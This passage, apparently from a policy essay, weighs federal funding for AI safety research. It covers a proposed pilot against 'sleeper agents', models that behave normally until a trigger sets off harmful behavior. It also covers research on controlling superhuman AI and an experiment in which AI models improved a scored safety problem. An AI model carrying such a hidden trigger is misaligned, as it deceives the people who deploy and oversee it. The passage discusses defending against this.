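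Research on hidden behavior is less ready for a large program. IFP has proposed a $250 million pilot against "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers harmful behavior, followed by a multibillion-dollar program. The pilot is a sensible size, but committing to the larger program before the pilot finds a reliable method would repeat DARPA's mistake with expert systems. The federal government can afford to start the pilot. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that federal commitments to the Genesis Mission have passed $5 billion, twenty times the cost of the pilot.

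Controlling superhuman AI most resembles the programs that fell short, because there is no agreed test for success and the basic science is incomplete. Lawfare criticizes the laboratories' research on how AI works as disjointed and calls for more federal support. The money would help, but DARPA's neglect of neural networks shows the risk of forcing the research into one plan. Many moderately sized teams that had to share their results would be more likely to succeed than one large project with a deadline.

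Parts of the problem may still become suitable for a crash program. In an experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models worked on an open question in AI safety for several days and achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers given similar time achieved 23 percent. The results could be scored, so the models could try many ideas and keep the best. Where researchers can make a vague safety goal equally measurable, a government could speed up the work just by paying for more compute.
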